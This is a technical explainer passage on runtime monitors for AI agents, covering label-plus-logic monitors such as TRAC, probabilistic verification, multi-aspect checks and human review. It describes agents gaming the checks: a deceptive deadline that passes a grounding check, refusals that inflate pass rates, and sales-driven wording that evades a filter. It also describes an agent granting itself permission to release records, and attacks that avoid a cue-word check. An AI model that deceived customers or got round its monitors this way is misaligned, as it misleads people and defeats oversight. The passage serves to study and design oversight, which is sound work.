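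Passing the test did not indicate a correct answer either. Across all runs, about 5% of correct answers passed, compared with about 30% of incorrect ones (including refusals). Under the ordinary prompt, the two larger models answered about half the questions correctly, but none of those answers passed. They had often answered without opening the file. The smallest model opened files more often but usually named the wrong location. It could pass by opening one file and wrongly naming that file as the answer.

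A version for the shop, with products, prices and dates as entities, would make similar mistakes. Suppose the agent looks up two products and receives this information:

| Product | Old price | Price now | Offer ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter coat | 100 euros | 80 euros | 30 June |
| Rain jacket | 75 euros | 60 euros | Tonight |

To hurry Ana, the agent writes, "The winter coat is 80 euros, and the offer ends tonight." This answer is deceptive, but it passes because every entity in it appears in the tool result. If the agent instead writes, "The winter coat is 80 euros, so you save 20 euros", the answer is honest and correct but fails because the figure 20 does not appear in the result.

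A better test could connect each date to its product and allow subtraction, but it would still need a rule for each kind of inference an honest answer might use. The existing test is more useful as a check on procedure. It takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time, and can flag an answer that names a file the agent never opened. That is a fault if the agent's instructions were to read the code first, even if the answer is right.

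### Optimizing against a stand-in

A machine-checkable stand-in for a legal or policy standard becomes less reliable once somebody tries to satisfy it. Before that, most messages that pass the check may well be honest. Afterwards, training or sales pressure favours whatever passes most easily, including messages that pass but violate the standard. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

In a mild example, the strict prompt in the grounding experiment raised the share of passing answers for all three models, but many of those answers were refusals. "I don't know" passes automatically because it names no file or function.

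| Model under the strict prompt | Share of passing answers that were refusals |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.7% |

The highest figure is imprecise because it corresponds to only about 11 of 12 passing answers. The prompt also explicitly allowed refusals, and an honest refusal is better than an invented file name. Under this prompt, the large Qwen model opened about seven more files per run, and its share of correct answers rose by ten percentage points. But its higher pass rate was almost no evidence that it supported more of its answers.

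Training could have a stronger effect because it changes the model itself. Elkoussy and Perez warn that a model rewarded only for its compliance score could learn to produce empty or nearly empty traces. The other two parts of their reward guard against this, but both need a known correct answer, which the shop doesn't have for most of its messages.

People can also exploit a stand-in. A marketing team that wants constant pressure on the shop's customers can end the coat offer every night and start another the next morning at a price one cent lower. The dates in the emails match the calendar, and the ban on restarting an offer at the same price never applies. The shop could extend the ban to similar prices, but the team could then change the product bundle. An agent rewarded for sales might discover the same tricks on its own, or write "I can't promise this price tomorrow", which states no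 deadline for the template to check.

A company can limit the damage by keeping the original standard in force alongside the checks, as US debt-collection law does when it lets evidence rebut the seven-call presumption. It can also keep some checks out of training and sales targets, so that passing them remains evidence of honesty. Finally, it can have someone judge a random sample of the messages that passed against the original standard. If the share of misleading messages in that sample rises while the pass rate stays the same, the agent or the people running it have probably found a gap in the checks.

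## Letting a classifier supply the facts and logic the verdict

The shop's checks on templates and dates can't catch a false claim that a coat is waterproof. To catch that, the shop could have a language model label each message, for example as "greets the customer", "discloses an address" or "deceptive". A temporal formula would then combine the labels into a verdict. Ferrando's *Watchdogs and Oracles* argues for combining language models with runtime verification, which can act as a guardrail, because the models recognise patterns well but make mistakes and offer no guarantees.

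### How TRAC divides the work

TRAC, the monitor by Alamdari and colleagues, uses a labeler to decide which atoms are true at each step. After each output from the agent, the labeler reads the conversation so far and returns the true atoms, which the monitor uses to rewrite its formula.

The labeler can be a language model, a trained classifier, an ordinary program or a person. It needs the earlier conversation because a message such as "yes, go ahead" is an approval only if it answers a proposal.

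One of their example rules requires a customer-service agent to greet the customer warmly and give its identification number before discussing anything else. As a formula, this could be `(not business) until (greeted and id_given)`. Suppose the agent's first message is "Hello Ana, this is agent 12, your refund is on its way." The rule is permanently satisfied if the labeler counts "Hello Ana" as a warm greeting, and permanently violated if it doesn't. The logic is exact either way, but the result depends on one debatable label.

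Alamdari and colleagues prove that later events can't overturn TRAC's verdicts, but the proof assumes a labeler that never assigns a wrong atom or omits a relevant one. If even one label is wrong, the theorem guarantees nothing. However, the witness contains both the labels and the text, so a reviewer can dispute one label without reconstructing the whole judgment.

The agent should not label its own events. In an example from *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), an agent responds to computer incidents while separate application code classifies content and validates approvals. The temporal monitor receives the resulting atoms but not the agent's notes, the raw reports or any credentials, which also limits how much private text the monitor handles.

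### Labeler plus logic against a judge of the whole log

The alternative is to give a language model the whole log and the rules in English and ask it to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two methods in three simulated environments:

- **Trucks:** the agent delivers 20 packages under 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1.
- **TextWorld:** it cooks a meal under four rules, such as examining each item in the step after taking it.
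- **ScienceWorld:** it does a measurement task under five rules, such as taking a substance's temperature before boxing it.

The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of real cases found, and equals 1 for a perfect checker. TRAC with a language model as labeler had the highest average F1 over 40 runs in all three environments. Small models labeling for TRAC scored higher than the largest models judging alone.

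Some judges also received examples of compliance and violation for each rule, and some received the correct atoms for every step, which did not reliably improve their scores. This is the best evidence for dividing the work between a classifier and logic, because it suggests that the judges struggled mainly with combining facts over time rather than recognising them.

The scoring favoured TRAC, however. The correct answers came from the version of TRAC that resets after each violation, running with perfect labels. That version can miss a second violation, for example if the cooking agent takes two items in a row and examines neither. A judge that reported both would lose points for the second. The size of this effect is unknown, and it can't explain why judges also missed violations that TRAC found.

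The labelers' accuracy varied more between environments than between models:

| Labeler | Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

Accuracy on Trucks is almost the same for the smallest and largest models, so the difficulty probably comes from the task. Whether a loading area is free, for example, depends on everything the agent loaded earlier. A poor labeler can also have high accuracy. If an atom is true of 2% of events, a program that always answers "false" is 98% accurate.

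These atoms are also much easier to label than "deceptive". An ordinary program could extract all of them from the simulation's state, which is how the researchers obtained perfect labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports results for a harder atom, whether an answer makes unsupported assertions. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic labeler marked the answers that made such assertions. The labeler sent ambiguous answers to DeepSeek V4 Pro and used simple rules for the rest. Compared with labels from another language model, it missed 58 of 169 unsupported answers and wrongly flagged 52 of the other 381, for an F1 of 0.67. On the ambiguous answers alone, F1 was 0.55.

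#### Testing the judges' sense of order

Alamdari and colleagues wrote artificial logs to isolate reasoning about time, with lines such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". The attributes were random, so a model could not predict that one event would follow another, as it might predict that a payment follows an invoice. The simple rule was that A happens and B happens later, and the complex rule was a tree of such sequences with 16 possible paths, all ending in the same event. Half the logs satisfied the rule being tested, so guessing would be right about half the time.

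| What the researchers increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models weakened from about 10 steps and fell almost to guessing; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models weakened too; smaller models fell to guessing |
| Number of rules judged at once, from 1 to 20 | Accuracy fell, especially in smaller models | Frontier models weakened too |
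| Number of things described in each step | Smaller models weakened; frontier models held up | Frontier models weakened too |

In the first test, the logs grew longer as the events moved apart, so length rather than distance may explain part of the decline. Rewording the rules did not reliably help, whether they were written in informal English, precise English, or precise English with the formula added.

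Much stronger models have appeared since and may do better on the same tests, but one newer result suggests that the weakness remains. *GlobeBench* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to rate simulated environments and compared its ratings with people's on 78 items. On one measure, the model gave low scores to nine items that every person had given full marks. In five of these, it had recalculated a sum, count or code from the history and got a different value from the reference answer.

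The models that Alamdari and colleagues tested also had no tools. A model judge that can run code could write a small program to check the order of events. A program would still be applying the logic, with the added risk that the model writes it incorrectly.

#### Acting before the violation

An extended version of TRAC tries to prevent violations by sampling how the agent might continue over the next three steps. If the estimated chance of a violation is too high, TRAC can generate five possible outputs and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations, add the rule at risk to the prompt, or take the next action from a copy of the model told only to obey the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these interventions reduced violations without a significant loss of task performance. A company would have to test which one suits its own agent.

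### How label errors add up

Suppose a labeler wrongly marks 1% of honest messages as deceptive, and its errors are independent. If the shop's agent sends 200 honest messages, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Even if the labeler wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest messages, a run of 200 honest messages has an 18% chance of a false alarm. To keep that chance below 5%, the labeler could make no more than about one error in 3,900 honest messages. The labeler for unsupported assertions wrongly flagged almost 14% of acceptable answers. At that rate, a ban on unsupported assertions would produce a false alarm in about 95% of runs with 20 acceptable messages.

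Missed labels hide real violations of a ban. For a duty, missed labels cause false alarms instead, and false labels hide violations. The table's figures are for 200 messages, assuming independent errors.

| Rule and what the agent did | Labeler's error | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Never deceive; no message was deceptive | Marks 1% of honest messages as deceptive | False alarm, 87% |
| Never deceive; one message was deceptive | Misses 10% of deceptive messages | Violation missed, 10% |
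| Never deceive; three messages were deceptive | Misses 10% of deceptive messages | All three missed, 0.1% |
| Say at some point that you are an AI; the agent never did | Finds the statement in 1% of messages without it | False pass, 87% |
| Say in every message that you are an AI; the agent always did | Misses the statement in 1% of messages | False alarm, 87% |

The second and third rows leave out false alarms on the other messages. If those were included, the monitor would usually return the correct verdict, "violated", but the witness might be an honest message.

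Real errors are rarely independent. If all 200 messages use the same template, a labeler that treats identical text alike will mislabel all of them or none. The chance of a false alarm is then about 1% instead of 87%, though the shop gets 200 alarms when it happens. But if the three deceptive messages have the same wording, the chance of missing all three is 10%, a hundred times higher than in the table. A sales team or an agent trained on sales could find such a wording by trial and error and keep using it. C-Trace's noise test deleted labels at random, so it did not measure this risk.

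An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the verdict will be wrong. A wrong label also has no effect if the formula doesn't depend on that atom at that moment. This may help explain how TRAC beat the judges on Trucks even though more than a fifth of its labels were wrong.

### Putting a limit on the chance of a violation

A classifier usually produces a probability, which a monitor has to turn into "true" or "false" before an ordinary formula can use it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the information this loses. An agent is about to send an outside service text that depends on two earlier messages. The classifier gives a 45% chance that the first message contains protected company information and a 25% chance that the second does. With a 50% cut-off, both become "false"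 and the monitor allows the call. But the chance that at least one message contains protected information is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70%.

Their monitor keeps the probabilities. Like FORGE, it uses Datalog rules, but each starting fact has a lower and an upper limit on its probability. The monitor calculates the highest probability of a violation consistent with those limits and blocks the action if it is too high.

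In one worked example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B, and emails the combined file to another company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The email leaks sensitive information if file B is sensitive, or if file A is sensitive and the redaction fails.

| Step | If the facts are independent | Worst case |
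|---|---|---|
| File A is sensitive and redaction fails | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | The smaller of 0.9 and 0.1 = 0.10 |
| The email contains sensitive data | 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272 | 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.30 |

In the worst case, the tool fails only when file A is sensitive and file B is not. If the company blocks any email with a leak risk of 30% or more, the worst-case method blocks this one and the independent calculation lets it through. The difference can be much larger when the agent runs the same redaction tool twice on a file. Assuming independence gives a 0.1², or 1%, chance that both runs fail. But a tool that overlooks a name the first time will probably overlook it again, so the true figure may be close to 10%.

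#### What "sound" means here

An exact calculation has to consider every combination of true and false facts, and each new fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem that tracks only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. They prove that the calculated risk is never lower than the exact worst case. They call the method "sound" because if the calculated risk is within the company's limit, so is the true risk. The calculated risk may be too high, in which case the monitor blocks harmless actions.

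The proof assumes that the starting probabilities are right. An engineer estimates them by running a tool on examples with known answers and taking a cautious upper limit on its failure rate. For example, a redaction tool with no failures in 300 trials has a failure rate of at most about 1%, at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to files like those in the trials.

The method also assumes that attackers can't make the tools fail more often. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest this could hold if the inputs come only from trusted sources or if the classifier resists manipulation, but they take it as given. The assumption is strong for agents that read outside emails, because an attacker can choose the text the classifier sees.

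The method reportedly balances security and usefulness better than earlier methods on benchmarks that include agents working in a command line. Long runs are harder because the worst-case risk adds up across messages. If each of 200 messages has a 1% chance of being deceptive, the total is 200%, which the method would cap at 100%. That result is sound but useless, since a monitor that acted on it would block everything. A company can get a lower figure by giving the monitor evidence about how errors are related, such as evidence that two tools fail independently, but it would need to justify that evidence.

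### Checking place, time and text separately

A monitor can also keep guesses apart from established facts without calculating probabilities. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, split each rule into conditions on place, time and text. Their main example is an agent that plans medical evacuations for an army. An aircraft with the protective medical marking may not carry military supplies across the front line. The agent makes four calls:

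1. It obtains the medical marking for the aircraft.
2. It plans a route across the front line.
3. It changes the cargo list. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but the description mentions ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

Each call is allowed on its own. To refuse the fourth, a monitor must store the marking, interpret the description and determine where the aircraft is.

The place check covers data as well as aircraft. It uses a map of locations, computer systems and the links between them, so it can detect, before a patient's record moves, that a new connection would let the record reach a forbidden system. The check is separate because no fixed MFOTL formula can express "reachable by any number of links" for networks of unlimited size.

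Each check returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The "presumably" verdicts are for judgments that rest on a guess, such as a classifier's label for a text, so a guess alone can't produce a definite violation. The merged verdict is the worst of the three checks' verdicts, and it records which checks produced it. The company decides whether to block a presumed violation or send it to a person.

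Kekatos and colleagues tested combinations of the checks on nine attacks and nine harmless runs.

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one check | 78% |
| Place and time | 56% |
| Time and text | 44% |
| Place and text | 33% |
| Place and time, with correct text labels supplied in advance | 33% |
| All three, blocking only definite violations | 11% |
| All three, also blocking presumed violations | 0% |

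None of these combinations blocked a harmless run. The row with labels supplied in advance represents labeling a company's documents once and then relying on logic. This approach fails because the agent writes new text that nobody could have labeled beforehand, such as a summary that still identifies a patient.

The researchers wrote the attacks against their own rules, and the zero result shows only that all three checks were needed to stop those attacks. The text check is a list of cue words, so an attacker could avoid it by describing ammunition in other words. The monitor made no errors in a further 400 generated scenarios in each of two settings, but these were variations on the same kinds of attack. In a live test with a small Llama model, with 12 runs per condition, no monitored run reached a forbidden state, but the monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls per run even when nobody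 was attacking. The agent could try another route after each refusal.

Another failure occurred because the agent had access to the tool that grants permission to release records. It gave itself permission, and the time check accepted it. Good labels would not have prevented this. The researchers fixed it by accepting only permissions issued by someone other than the agent.

### Classifier, human reviewer or no verdict

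For an atom such as "this message is deceptive", the shop can use a classifier, ask a person, or leave the atom undecided in a residual policy. The costs below assume 10,000 messages a month and one minute of a person's time per message.

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | Standing as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | One model call per message | Depends on the model, its version, the prompt and the settings | An estimate, as good as its measured error rate on similar messages |
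| Human reviewer | About 167 hours | Reviewers can disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions | A judgment by a named person who can explain it |
| Left undecided | Nothing until somebody needs an answer | The same log always leaves the same question | No evidence either way |

Changing the classifier can change the verdict. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) used a pattern-matching program and three language models to check 1,000 records of models' reasoning about suspicious payments. On one of three questions, the share of records that passed ranged from 70.3% to 80.1%, depending on which model labelled them. Agreement was better on the other two. Some of the disagreement with the program may be due to the language models receiving shortened versions of 400 records. Asking the same model several times can make its answers more consistent, and Elkoussy and Perez based each of their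 judge's verdicts on five samples. This takes several times as much compute and doesn't correct an error that the model makes every time.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Kekatos and colleagues note in their fact-checking survey that professional fact-checkers use different rating scales, with no agreed way to convert one into another. *Skill Coverage* (2026) therefore measures agreement between people first, then compares a model's labels with theirs on the same sample. If two reviewers often disagree about what is deceptive, the shop needs to define the term more clearly before it tries to improve the classifier.

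Some classifiers do well under such a check. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a manual review that confirmed 96% of 272 automated verdicts on an agent for brain-imaging research. The other 11 differed by one step on a scale, and none marked a supported claim as unsupported or the reverse. The reviewers could see the recorded verdicts, which may have raised the level of agreement. The review also did not test how well a model would recognise deceptive marketing.

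The shop could combine the three methods. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 messages are deceptive, and the classifier misses 10% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags about 118 messages, of which 18 are deceptive. A person can read all 118 in two hours, and a single confirmed case is enough to establish that the agent broke the honesty rule. The two deceptive messages the classifier missed are among the other 9,882. If the person also reads a random 300 of those, the chance of finding at least one of the two is about 6%. The shop should record the messages nobody has read as undecided, not as honest.
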